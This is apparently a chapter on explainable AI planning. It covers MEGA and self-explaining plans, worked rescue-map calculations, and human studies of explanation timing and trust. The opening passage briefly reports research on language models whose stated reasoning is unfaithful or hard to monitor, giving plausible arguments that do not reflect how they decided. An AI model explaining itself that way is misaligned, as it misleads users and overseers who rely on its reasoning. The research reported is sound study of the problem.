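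Later models trained specifically to reason seem to do better. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions and tested whether models could describe how a cue had influenced their answers. Three reasoning models described this influence much more reliably than ordinary models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chua and Evans also found evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's responses, makes explanations less faithful. Their tasks were artificial, and describing a cue's influence is only one part of faithfulness.

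*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. A model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be a sound account of how the model compares rivers. Reasoning models were generally more faithful on such tests, but not entirely faithful.

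*Lie to Me* (2026) discusses research that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how easily someone can follow what a model is doing from its reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out important factors. The paper also reviews work suggesting that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user, in which case a user who sees only the answer gets the less reliable account.

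A designer can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the model again. Suppose an assistant says it recommended a hotel because the hotel is quiet. If it still recommends that hotel after the designer deletes the word "quiet" from the description, quietness did not decide the choice. Each test requires at least one more run, and someone has to decide which facts to change, so checking an explanation can take far more work than producing it.

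## Choosing to conform, to explain or to do some of each

An agent that knows what it would cost to conform and what it would cost to explain can look for the mixture with the lowest total. Chakraborti and colleagues gave a rule for this in 2019. The agent chooses a plan $\pi$ and a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ that together minimise

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \left( C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R} \right).$$

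Here $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of corrections, and the part in brackets is the conformity cost. The agent must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be the best one in the person's mental model after the corrections.

The weight $\alpha$ is the number of corrections the agent would give to avoid one unit of conformity cost, so a high $\alpha$ favours explaining. (In explicable planning, $\alpha$ was the weight on the distance from the expected plan, and a high value favoured conforming.)

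The plan has to be the best one in the person's corrected mental model, so the agent cannot simply choose the plan that suits it and explain nothing. Whatever mix of conforming and explaining it chooses, the person should end up unable to think of a better plan.

### The MEGA search

Chakraborti and colleagues call their planner MEGA, short for Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm. Like the search for a minimally complete explanation, it goes through possible versions of the mental model, but it does not start with a fixed plan:

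1. Start with the mental model as it is, with no corrections.
2. Take the untested version with the fewest corrections. Find every plan that is best in that version, and pick the one that costs the agent least.
3. Score the version by adding its number of corrections to $\alpha$ times the plan's conformity cost. Keep a record of the version with the lowest score so far.
4. If the plan is also one of the agent's own best plans, stop. Return the plan and corrections with the lowest recorded score.
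5. Otherwise, make a new version for each remaining difference by correcting that difference alone, and return to step 2.

The search can safely stop at step 4. The conformity cost there is zero, so the score is just the number of corrections, and every untested version has at least as many.

Suppose the robot that has to photograph a spot in a damaged building knows about one closed passage and two new openings that the commander doesn't, and their models are otherwise the same. Clearing the rubble would take the robot 4 more units of effort than its best route.

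With no corrections, the commander's best plan uses the closed passage, so the robot can't carry it out. If the robot tells her only that the passage has closed, digging becomes the best plan she can find, with a score of $1 + 4\alpha$. No pair of corrections improves on this, because the new route needs both openings and she would still prefer the old passage if she didn't know it had closed. Making all three corrections justifies the robot's best route, with a score of 3, and the search stops. The robot digs if $1 + 4\alpha < 3$, that is, if $\alpha$ is below 0.5.

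The order of the search does not depend on $\alpha$, so an agent that saves the corrections and conformity cost of every version it tests can choose again without a new search. For instance, if the radio link weakens halfway through a mission, the robot can lower $\alpha$ and recalculate the scores.

Choosing the plan and explanation together can also shorten the explanation without making the agent's plan worse. Suppose a robot has two equally short routes, one that takes four corrections to justify and another that takes one. A method that chooses a route first may pick the one that needs four, but MEGA finds the route that needs a single correction.

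### Extreme values of the weight

At $\alpha = 0$, conformity cost doesn't count, and the agent chooses whichever plan needs the fewest corrections. It says nothing if it can carry out one of the plans the person expects. Otherwise it still has to explain something, as the robot with the closed passage does. Zero is a poor setting in practice because two plans that each need one correction get the same score, even if one takes an hour longer. A very small positive weight would break the tie in favour of the faster plan.

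For the opposite extreme, Chakraborti and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the total number of differences between the two models. They argue that the agent then keeps its own best plan and gives the smallest explanation that justifies it. With ten differences, an explanation never needs more than ten corrections, and a plan that costs one unit more than the best scores at least 10 because $\alpha = 10$.

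The argument works only if plans with different costs differ by at least one unit. Suppose the next-best plan costs 0.2 units more. At $\alpha = 10$ its penalty is 2, so the agent will choose it if doing so saves three corrections. A designer could cause this by accident by measuring costs in hours, which makes a 12-minute detour cost 0.2. To restore the guarantee, she can set $\alpha$ to the number of differences divided by the smallest possible gap between plan costs, which is 50 here.

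The Mars rover example shows how the switching point depends on the task. For one image, conforming adds five actions and explaining takes six corrections. If these are the only options, the rover conforms when $5\alpha < 6$, which means $\alpha$ is below 1.2. If its plan includes ten such images, conforming adds 50 actions, but the same six corrections cover all of them. The switching point then falls to 0.12. In the three rover problems that Chakraborti and colleagues plotted, the planner had moved to the full explanation by the time $\alpha$ reached 1.

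### What the approximate version loses

Step 2 requires finding every best plan in each version of the mental model, and there can be very many. A task with ten separate choices between two equally good steps has 1,024 best plans. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore ran their tests with an approximate version, MEGA-approx, that checks only the first best plan it finds.

This can make the planner miss a good solution. Suppose that after one correction, the commander would consider two routes equally good, unaware that one has collapsed. If the planner finds the collapsed route first, it rejects it because the robot can't take it, then moves on without trying the other route, which would have worked. The plan it eventually returns still looks best to her, but it may come with more corrections than she needed. The planner therefore no longer guarantees the shortest explanation or, at $\alpha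 = 0$, the most explicable plan.

### A calculation from the rescue missions

Chakraborti and colleagues report the average number of corrections and the average plan cost for three kinds of plan in their mock rescue missions. The table adds the conformity cost and the score at three values of $\alpha$.

| Plan | Corrections | Plan cost | Conformity cost | Score at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Score at $\alpha = 0.3$ | Score at $\alpha = 1$ |
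|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's best | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 10.5 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

Conforming fully scores lower than the balanced plan when

$$10.5\alpha < 1 + 3\alpha,$$

that is, when $\alpha$ is below about 0.13. The balanced plan scores lower than the robot's best plan when $1 + 3\alpha < 2.5$, or when $\alpha$ is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the robot should take its best route and explain it in full.

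The first correction lowers the average plan cost the most, from 16 to 8.5. The remaining 1.5 corrections lower it by only 3 more units, or 2 units each. A robot can therefore avoid most of the conformity cost even if its commander has time for only one message.

These thresholds are calculated only from averages over different sets of problems: 124 cases for the robot's best plan, 25 for balanced plans and 40 for explicable plans. To find the right thresholds for a particular map, a designer would need all three plans for that map.

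### Explaining as a step in the plan

In MEGA, the explanation accompanies the plan. The later method of Sreedharan and colleagues treats giving a correction as an action in the plan, with its own cost. They call the result a self-explaining plan because some of its steps help the observer understand the others.

The planner uses one model that combines three kinds of facts: what is true of the robot's situation, what the person believes about that situation, and what she has learned about how the robot's actions work. The robot can take an action only if it is both actually possible and looks possible to her.

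For example, suppose the robot can drive from P1 to P2 only if the path is clear, but the person thinks it can drive over debris. Write $\mathcal{B}(x)$ for "she believes $x$", and $\mu$ for "she has learned that this move needs a clear path". In the combined model, the move has the precondition

$$at_{P1} \wedge \mathcal{B}(at_{P1}) \wedge clear \wedge (\mu \rightarrow \mathcal{B}(clear)).$$

The robot can make the move only if it is at P1, she believes it is there, and the path is clear. If she knows that the move needs a clear path, she must also believe the path is clear. An explanatory action tells her about this requirement, which makes $\mu$ true. If she thinks the path is blocked, the explanation makes the move look impossible to her, so the robot has to correct that belief too. The planner can detect this problem before the robot says anything.

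Ordinary actions can change her beliefs in the same way. For example, a robot can open a door only if the door is unlocked. A designer can add to the action's effects that an observer who sees the door open comes to believe it was unlocked, so the robot doesn't have to announce this. The method depends on her watching the robot or a simulation of it, and a designer should use it sparingly. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest limiting such effects to simple inferences, so that the robot doesn't count on the observer working backwards through the whole plan.

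MEGA's rule requires more than a plan that looks possible to the commander. On the rescue map, the lowest-cost plan that looks possible to her comes with a message about only the passage from P2 to P3, and after that message she still prefers the route through P16. To prevent this, each time the planner completes a plan, it checks whether her corrected model contains a lower-cost one and, if so, rejects the plan.

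### The rescue map with prices

Sreedharan and colleagues assign a cost to each action on the journey from P1 to P17. Most actions cost 10, driving through a door costs 20 and clearing rubble costs 50. Here, $c$ denotes the cost of a message.

The robot's best route takes eight moves, for a cost of 80, and needs two messages, one for each passage the commander is wrong about. The route through the door at P8 takes seven moves, plus opening the door and driving through it, for a cost of 100. It needs only the message about P16, since the commander can see for herself that the door opens.

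| Route | Cost of actions | Messages | Total | Total at $c = 1$ | Total at $c = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2, P3, P4, P11, P13, P14, P18 | 80 | 2 | $80 + 2c$ | 82 | 280 |
| P7, door at P8, P9, P10, P13, P14, P18 | 100 | 1 | $100 + c$ | 101 | 200 |

The totals are equal when $80 + 2c = 100 + c$, which gives $c = 20$ per message. Below that value the robot should explain its best route, and above it the robot should use the door. Sreedharan and colleagues' software likewise produced the best route at $c = 1$ and the door route at $c = 100$.

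The door plan printed in their paper goes from P13 to P14 and then from P18 to P17, with no move from P14 to P18. The robot's best route includes that move, so it seems to have been left out of the printed list by mistake. Without it, the door route would cost 90 and the break-even price would be 10. The choices at prices of 1 and 100 would stay the same.

The door route is worth taking only because opening the door informs the commander. If the robot had to tell her that the door was unlocked, the total would be $100 + 2c$, which is more than $80 + 2c$ whatever the value of $c$. A planner that didn't account for what she learns by watching would never choose this route.

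Assigning a cost to each message is another way to set $\alpha$. An agent that minimises the cost of its actions plus $c$ per message makes the same choices as under the 2019 rule with $\alpha = 1/c$, provided that only messages change the person's beliefs. For example, $c = 20$ corresponds to $\alpha = 0.05$.

### When the agent is sure to keep its best plan

A designer may want an agent to explain itself without ever giving up its best plan. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that messages have to be cheap enough for this. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the cost of the agent's best plan and the next higher cost that any plan has. If giving every possible correction would cost no more than $\Delta$ in total, the agent keeps a best plan, justifies it with a minimally complete explanation, and picks whichever of its best plans is cheapest to justify. Even the longest explanation then costs no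 more than changing the plan. (A careful designer would keep the total strictly below $\Delta$, because at exact equality a worse plan that needs no explanation could tie with the best one.)

Finding $\Delta$ exactly is hard, so the paper gives two lower bounds. If every action costs 1, $\Delta$ is at least 1. If costs vary, the paper uses the difference between the lowest and second-lowest action costs. This second bound can fail. If actions cost either 3 or 5, the bound is 2, but a plan with three actions of cost 3 costs 9 and a plan with two actions of cost 5 costs 10, so $\Delta$ may be only 1.

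For whole-number costs, the greatest common divisor of the action costs is a safe bound, since all plan costs are multiples of it. On the rescue map it is 10. The two models differ there on three points (the two passages and the door), so the guarantee holds as long as three messages together cost less than 10. The theorem assumes that only messages inform the observer, so strictly it covers a version of the map in which the commander learns nothing from watching the door. The guarantee is also conservative, since the robot keeps its best route until a message costs 20.

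### How hard the planning is

Sreedharan and colleagues also show that finding a valid self-explaining plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve the problems in this class using memory that grows only as a power of the problem's size, though the time may grow exponentially. Ordinary planning of this kind is also PSPACE-complete, so adding an observer doesn't move the problem into a harder class. Finding a self-explaining plan is at least as hard as ordinary planning, which is the special case where the two models are identical. It stays in PSPACE because the combined model is only a fixed multiple larger than the original ones.

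The theorem covers plans that work in both the agent's model and the corrected mental model, but not the extra check that the person can think of no better plan. Two problems in the same complexity class can also take very different amounts of time in practice, so the tests are more informative than the theorem.

Sreedharan and colleagues compared their method with the approximate version of MEGA on 15 problems in each of five standard planning domains.

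| Domain | Solved by combined model | Average time | Solved by approximate MEGA | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 569 s | 13 | 2,319 s |
| Elevator | 15 | 59 s | 1 | 3,382 s |
| Gripper | 5 | 2,302 s | 6 | 2,094 s |
| Driverlog | 4 | 2,740 s | 2 | 3,159 s |
| Satellite | 2 | 3,187 s | 0 | 3,600 s |

The paper gives a limit of 30 minutes per problem and counts each failure as 1,800 seconds, so no average could be above 1,800, but eight of the ten are. The approximate version of MEGA solved none of the Satellite problems and has an average of exactly 3,600 seconds, which suggests that the real limit was an hour. But that doesn't fit the Gripper results. The combined model failed on ten of those problems, which at 3,600 seconds each would put its average at 2,400 or more, but the reported average is 2,302.

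The averages are therefore unreliable, and the number of problems solved is better evidence. The combined method solved 39 of 75 and approximate MEGA solved 22. Most of that lead comes from the Elevator problems. In the other four domains the scores were nearly equal, at 24 and 21 out of 60, although finding the optimal mixture, as the combined method does, is a harder task. Both methods failed on most of the Gripper, Driverlog and Satellite problems, so neither was ready for a robot that has to decide quickly. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2024) later brought the two lines of work together in *Planning with mental models*, and present self-explaining plans as a way to find the best trade-off without searching through versions of the mental model.

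### Leaving some surprise unexplained

Both methods so far require the person to end up fully satisfied with the plan, which can be excessive. If the robot takes a corridor a few steps longer than the one the commander expected, she may hardly notice, and a message about it would waste her time.

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues give a more general objective that allows for this. The agent minimises

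$$w_\pi \, C(\pi, M^R) + w_E \, C(\mathcal{E}) + w_S \, S(\pi, M^R_h + \mathcal{E}).$$

$C(\mathcal{E})$ is the explanation cost, and $S$ is a penalty for whatever still seems wrong with the plan after the explanation. The three weights set the importance of the plan's cost, $C(\mathcal{E})$ and $S$. If the designer requires $S$ to be zero and each correction costs 1, the objective becomes the 2019 rule, with $\alpha = w_\pi / w_E$. If she also requires the plan to be one of the agent's best, only the explanation cost is left to minimise.

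The book illustrates the objective on the map from P1 to P17. All three weights are 1, a message carries a penalty of 50, and the penalty for surprise grows exponentially with how much worse the plan looks than the person's favourite. With these settings, the robot digs through the rubble and sends no message. If the plan had to satisfy the person completely, the robot would also tell them that the passage at P16 is blocked.

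Suppose the penalty is $e^d$, where $d$ is the plan's extra cost as the person sees it, and one message would reduce $d$ to zero. When $d$ is 3, the message lowers the penalty from about 20 to 1, which is less than the message's cost of 50, so the robot should stay silent. When $d$ is 4, the message lowers the penalty from about 55 to 1, and the robot should explain. If the plan looks impossible to the person, $d$ is infinite and the robot should explain however much the message costs. For example, it could not take the P2 route without explaining, because she thinks that passage is on fire.

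Sreedharan and colleagues got a similar result from the version of the map with numerical penalties when they treated the commander's satisfaction as desirable but not required. With a penalty of 100 per message, the robot still went through the door but no longer mentioned P16. This objective favors that choice whenever the penalty for leaving her puzzled is below 100. But she still believes the passage at P16 is open, and this objective, like the one for explicable planning, has no term for the harm a false belief can do.

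The same kind of objective can balance talking against acting when the person doesn't know the robot's goal. The robot can take a longer path that makes its goal obvious, or state the goal in one message and take the shorter one. If the person knows the goal but can't tell which route the robot will take, the robot can commit in advance, for example by saying that it will visit the north room before the south one. For these cases, the book replaces $S$ with the probability that the person assigns to the right goal or plan. That term needs a negative weight because the agent minimises the total and a higher probability is better.

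### Comparing unlike costs

The obvious complaint about all of these formulas is that they add up quantities with no natural common unit. A correction is something for a commander to read and think about, while conformity cost may be minutes of driving or battery charge.

The complaint does not show that an agent can avoid such a rate. A robot that digs for 4 minutes to save two corrections has treated each correction as worth at least 2 minutes, even if nobody wrote that number down. Writing the weight down at least lets people inspect and dispute it.

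Sometimes a designer can convert both costs to time. Suppose the commander needs 15 seconds to take in each correction, and a minute of her time matters as much as a minute of the robot's. One minute of conformity cost is then worth four corrections, so $\alpha$ should be 4. If she is directing several teams and her time matters five times as much, $\alpha$ should be 0.8. If a trapped survivor is waiting for the robot, delay matters more and $\alpha$ should rise again. These figures are debatable, but someone who knows the mission can estimate them and use them to set $\alpha$, rather than choosing a weight directly.

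The weight also doesn't have to be exact, though an estimate that is wrong by a factor of eight can do a good deal of harm. Suppose the right value is 0.4. On the averages from the rescue missions, the balanced plan then scores 2.2. A designer who sets $\alpha$ at 0.6 gets the robot's best plan with its full explanation, which scores 2.5 at the right value and is worse by the equivalent of 0.3 corrections. If she sets it at 0.05, the robot conforms fully and scores 4.2, which is worse by the equivalent of 2 corrections.

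Units are a more serious problem for the three-weight objective if the surprise penalty is exponential. Changing from minutes to half-minutes doubles every cost. In the 2019 rule, a designer can cancel this by halving $\alpha$. In the exponential penalty, the doubling turns $e^3$ (about 20) into $e^6$ (about 403), and no change of weight will undo this for all plans at once. The designer would also have to rescale the costs inside the penalty.

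A weighted sum can also rule out a useful compromise whatever the value of $\alpha$. In the averages from the rescue missions, the balanced plan has one correction and a conformity cost of 3. If its conformity cost were 7 instead, it would score $1 + 7\alpha$. Conforming fully would score lower for every $\alpha$ below about 0.29, and the robot's best plan would score lower for every $\alpha$ above about 0.21. These ranges overlap, so one of the two always beats the balanced plan, and as $\alpha$ rises the agent would switch directly from no corrections to the full explanation. A commander with time for only one message might still prefer the balanced plan. In that case, it is better to allow at most one correction and minimise the conformity cost within that limit.

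Counting corrections also understates the effort a person needs to follow them. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati treat the difference between what a system and its user can work out as a central problem in explanation, and address it by simplifying the model that the system explains. An agent that uses the 2019 rule with a plain count of corrections will tend to explain too much to people who find them hard to follow.

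### Who sets the weight

Chakraborti and colleagues leave $\alpha$ to the designer, who usually neither bears the loss from a less efficient plan nor has to follow the explanations. A delivery company has a reason to set $\alpha$ high, because it saves money when its robots take the cheapest routes, and the people who have to read the explanations work for someone else. If the maker of a home robot worries more about complaints that the robot talks too much, it has a reason to set $\alpha$ low, and the robot will then act on its owner's mistakes without correcting them.

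Chakraborti and colleagues propose learning $\alpha$ from the person using the robot. They found that people differed greatly in how often they asked for explanations, so a single value is unlikely to suit everyone. They also suggest that a robot could adjust $\alpha$ when its situation changes, such as when it has more bandwidth.

Requests for explanations are weak evidence about $\alpha$. A person may ask rarely because she understands the plan, because she is busy, or because earlier answers didn't help. A robot that takes her silence to mean that she dislikes explanations will lower $\alpha$ and conform more, which gives her even less reason to ask. When she does ask, her request shows that she was puzzled, but not how much delay she would accept to avoid it.

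The robot could learn more by asking her to choose. On the map with the closed passage, digging takes one correction and the best route takes three. If she would rather have the robot dig when digging adds 4 minutes, then $1 + 4\alpha < 3$, and her $\alpha$ is below 0.5 per minute. If she would rather hear the full explanation when digging adds 10 minutes, then $1 + 10\alpha > 3$, and her $\alpha$ is above 0.2. Together, these two answers would put her $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.5.

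The human can say how much delay or explanation she will accept, but her answers should not settle everything, because she can't judge the harm of being wrong about something when she doesn't know she is wrong. The formulas don't count that harm either. Facts she needs for other decisions, such as a closed passage on a search team's route, therefore belong outside the trade-off between conforming and explaining. A designer can require the agent to report them, and let it weigh only the corrections whose sole purpose is to make its own plan look sensible.

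## When to give the explanation and whether it helps

A correction helps the commander only if it reaches her while she can still act on it, so an agent that has decided to explain must choose when to do so. It must also work out which of its actions need explaining. The planning methods assume that a correct explanation removes the surprise, but experiments with people only partly support this.

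### Before, during or after the act

If the rescue robot explains its route before it sets off, the commander can object. She may know that the floor beyond P3 is weak. But explaining first delays the robot, and it may explain moves she would never have noticed.

If the agent waits to explain until it turns towards P2, she can see the move it is talking about, but she may already have ordered it to stop. Suppose the message takes her 30 seconds, and a mistaken order to stop delays the team by 5 minutes, including the explanation that follows. Waiting to see whether she is puzzled then saves time only if the chance of such an order is below 10%.

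An explanation can be shorter if it comes after the act. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a person who sees an action succeed can correct her own map. After the commander watches the robot drive from P2 to P3 unharmed, she can conclude that there is no fire, and the robot only has to tell her about the closed passage at P16. But by then she can no longer stop the drive, which would have mattered if the robot's heat sensor had failed.

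The deadline for an explanation depends on which decision it could change. Once the robot has reached P17, news of the closed passage can't affect the robot's journey, but the news can still help a second team that leaves an hour later. Before an agent does something irreversible, such as emptying a store of samples, it has to tell anyone who might object.

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, compared early and late explanations of failures. They showed 186 online participants videos of a Fetch robot putting a screw into a kit of gearbox parts. In one video the screw bin was empty, in another someone moved the bin while the robot was looking for screws, and in a third the tray for the kit was out of reach. Each participant saw all three failures, each with a different message:

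- The bare message came after the failure and reported only that the robot could not complete its task.
- The reactive message also came after the failure, and named the step that had failed.
- The proactive message came before the robot tried the step that would fail, and gave the cause.

| Message | Right cause, empty bin | Right cause, moved bin | Right cause, tray out of reach | Trust (1–7) | Came at an appropriate time (1–7) |
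|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 24% | 59% | 33% | 3.66 | 3.76 |
| Reactive | 38% | 57% | 39% | 4.08 | 4.35 |
| Proactive | 63% | 73% | 81% | 4.47 | 5.52 |

The proactive message did best on every measure, and 127 of the 186 participants preferred it. But it was also the only one that gave the cause, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of content. Content seems to have mattered, because participants thought the reactive message was better timed than the bare one, even though both came at the same point. A late message that gave the cause would have made a fairer comparison.

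The empty bin case also shows how a true explanation can mislead. The reactive message was that the robot could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. Of the people who heard this, 52% wrongly concluded that there were screws in the bin and the robot had failed to see them, compared with only 5% after the bare message. A worker who made this mistake would check the robot's camera instead of refilling the bin.

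### Choosing which actions to explain

A robot that explains every action will annoy people, and one that never explains will confuse them. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, propose a simple rule for robots that choose ready-made plans to suit their beliefs and goals. For each action $a$, the robot keeps a set $\mathcal{N}(a)$ of the actions that the person would expect next. It then works as follows:

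1. On adopting a plan, take each pair of consecutive actions, $a_i$ and $a_{i+1}$.
2. If $a_{i+1}$ is not in $\mathcal{N}(a_i)$, mark it as needing an explanation.
3. Add $a_{i+1}$ to $\mathcal{N}(a_i)$, so that the pair counts as expected from then on.
4. Just before carrying out a marked action, explain it. Give the conditions that led to the current plan and to any larger plan it belongs to, and name the coming action that will change one of those conditions.

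In one example, a user asks a robot to clear cups from a table and load them into the dishwasher. She expects it to go to the table, but it drives to the dishwasher first. The robot explains that the dishwasher is closed and it is going to open the door.

If the sets start empty, the robot explains every new pair once. A designer can add obvious pairs in advance, such as opening a door and driving through it. The robot can also keep separate sets for different people, since the person who told it to clean the kitchen knows why it is going there, but her flatmate may not.

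These sets are a very crude mental model because they record which action tends to follow which, but not why. If the robot later goes to the dishwasher first for a different reason, it won't explain itself because it has already explained that pair of actions.

The procedure as printed also has two gaps. It adds a pair to the set of expected pairs as soon as the robot adopts the plan, so if the robot drops the plan before explaining, it will wrongly treat the pair as familiar later. It also never tests a plan's first action, because nothing precedes it in the plan, although the drive to the dishwasher could well be a first action. A designer could close both gaps by updating the set only after the explanation and comparing each plan's first action with the last action of the previous plan.

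Wang and colleagues built a prototype in Jason, a programming platform for such agents, and ran it in a simulated household, showing that the rule works as software. They did not test whether the prototype's explanations came at the right moments for people.

Their evidence that surprise is the right trigger comes from a survey of 33 students and academics. Participants read about kitchen scenes in which the robot did something unexpected, rated their surprise from 1 to 5, and answered whether they would want an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 5.62. For a surprise rating $s$, the fitted model is

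$$\frac{P}{1 - P} = 0.22 \times 3.30^{\,s},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the person wants an explanation. That gives about 89% at a rating of 3, but still 42% at a rating of 1, which meant "not at all surprised". A robot that explained only surprising actions would therefore disappoint some people. The estimate is rough, because the 120 answers came from 33 people and every scene was imaginary.

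The same participants rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness. Those that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.4 out of 5. Adding an irrelevant later action lowered this to 4.1, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.9. Explanations that only named the action or the overall goal scored about 1.5 and 1.6. These included statements the user already knew to be true, such as "I am cleaning the kitchen."

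In a larger study, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 participants 16 videos and asked how, if at all, the robot should respond afterwards. The videos, listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024), cover errors, inabilities, uncertainty, breaches of social norms, unforeseen circumstances, inefficient behaviour and ordinary success. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every kind of situation except ordinary success. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, suited far fewer situations.

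People may want an explanation even when the robot has already given a sign of what went wrong. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 online participants watched a robot fail to hand over a cup, without knowing that the cup was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how the robot moved and whether it shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in all six versions. They asked why the robot had disobeyed when it shook its head without moving its arm, and what it was trying to do when it kept moving its arm.

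The participants lost nothing by giving these answers, and a busy person might want fewer explanations than she asks for in a questionnaire. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiou and colleagues that came closer to real work. It compared robots that explained themselves always, only on request or never in a virtual search-and-rescue task, and found that well-timed explanations improved the team's performance. A robot might also decide when to explain by watching the person, and *When, What, and How to Explain?* describes work on using eye gaze as a cue.

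### How often people ask

In 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues tested balanced plans with 27 participants, who played the commander in mock rescue missions with 12 maps each. On each map, participants saw a route and had to decide whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. They knew that their map might differ from the robot's. They could ask for an explanation, which came as changes to their map, but asking carried a penalty.

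Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points each time they requested an explanation and none for skipping a map. The researchers also warned them of a 400-point penalty for accepting a route that could not work, although the set contained no such routes. Participants received $10 plus a bonus that depended on their score.

On six of the maps, participants saw the robot's best plan. On the others, they saw either an explicable plan with no explanation available or a balanced plan with a short one. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map, and failed to ask 20–25% of the time when their map showed a better route. They asked for explanations about equally often with balanced plans and with the robot's best plans, as the researchers had predicted, because both look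 inefficient until the robot explains them.

The scoring makes the requests hard to interpret. Suppose a player thinks her answer has a probability $p$ of being right, and that an explanation would settle the matter. Asking is then worth 45 points, so it pays whenever

$$50p - 20(1 - p) < 45,$$

which means whenever $p$ is below about 0.93. A player who is 90% sure should ask. She also has good reason for doubt when the route matches her map, since the map may be out of date. Her request may show caution more than surprise, and Chakraborti and colleagues also put these requests down partly to the caution that the game rewarded.

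Chakraborti and colleagues think the missing requests were mostly due to the limits of people's reasoning. A player who doesn't notice the better route on her own map has no reason to find the robot's route odd. The planner would still classify the robot's route as inexplicable, so a robot relying on the planner would explain something that hadn't puzzled her.

The comparison is too small to support firm conclusions. It uses two maps and 54 responses, of which 13 were for explicable plans and 12 for balanced ones. People asked for an explanation in about four of the 13 responses to explicable plans (a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 61%) and nine of the 12 responses to balanced plans (75%, with an interval of 43% to 95%). The data fit the idea that people ask for fewer explanations when a plan matches their expectations, but they can't show how many fewer. Twelve responses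 are also too few to establish that balanced plans prompt as many requests as the robot's best plans.

The totals don't add up either. Twenty-seven people with 12 maps each can give at most 324 responses, but the paper reports 382. An earlier paper by the same group, apparently about the same 27 people, reports the same comparison with 40 explicable plans, 25 balanced ones and 382 others. The two papers should therefore count as one small experiment with an unresolved error in its records, not as two experiments that agree.

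### What people believe and do afterwards

That earlier paper also tested whether explanations work. In its first study, Chakraborti and colleagues had 22 people play the robot. Each saw the true map and a teammate's outdated one, and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the teammate's map. The researchers asked 12 participants to show that each plan was correct and the best available, and this group mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers asked the other ten to do the same with as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

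People can evidently produce the kinds of explanation that the planners compute. But the participants were following instructions to mark up the map, so the study doesn't show that they would choose to explain that way. They agreed more strongly that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many also added written comments, in which some compared the plan with particular alternatives or worked out the difference in plan cost.

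In the second study, the 27 players judged the robot's routes, and a large majority of those who asked for an explanation reached the right conclusion. Some explanations proved only that a route would work, and players usually recognised that these did not show it was the best. Most players found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. This is the most direct evidence that correcting a person's model can make a puzzling plan look right to them. However, the study used small maps, gave players a financial incentive to think carefully, and had no comparison group that played without explanations.

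A stricter test is whether people act better after an explanation. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on finding treasure in a maze. In the first, 50 people who could see each whole map wrote directions for a partner who could see only the area nearby. Each person did this for 24 maps, producing 1,200 explanations in total.

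The researchers then scored each set of directions by having a language model turn it into guidance for a simulated player. A set scored well if the player reached the treasure reliably, took a short path and rarely had to go back to the directions for a new plan. For each map, the researchers picked one good, one medium and one bad set.

Fifty other people rated these examples, 50 searched for the treasure without directions, and 150 searched with them. Directions shortened the path by about 7.7 steps on average, and each increase in quality, from bad to medium or medium to good, saved another 3.7 steps. Raters also found the better directions more helpful. Word count barely predicted those ratings once the researchers accounted for the simulation score, which is another reason not to judge an explanation by its length.

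Combining instructions with the goal's location helped on difficult maps. Someone who makes a mistake can no longer follow a list of turns, but can recover if they also know that the treasure is in the top-left corner. A commander who hears why the robot chose its route may benefit in a similar way when conditions change. The experiments did not test this, as they used instructions that people wrote for other people, not a robot's explanations of its own behaviour.

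The simulated player, a language model, was also an imperfect stand-in for a human. Zhou and colleagues found 15 explanations that people rated highly but the model could not use well, and 19 that the model used well but people rated poorly. People liked long, explicit directions that confused the model, while the model did well with short ones that people found uninformative. An agent that tested its explanations only on a language model could therefore choose ones that people find too brief.

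### When the person understands and still objects

A person can understand an explanation and still think the agent chose badly. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, tested this in a simulated military mission. Participants followed a virtual human or a robot that warned them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the agent told them either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

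The researchers measured three kinds of trustworthiness: ability, benevolence (whether the partner cares about the participant's welfare) and integrity (whether it follows acceptable principles). Explaining an error repaired all three, but explaining a choice repaired only ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

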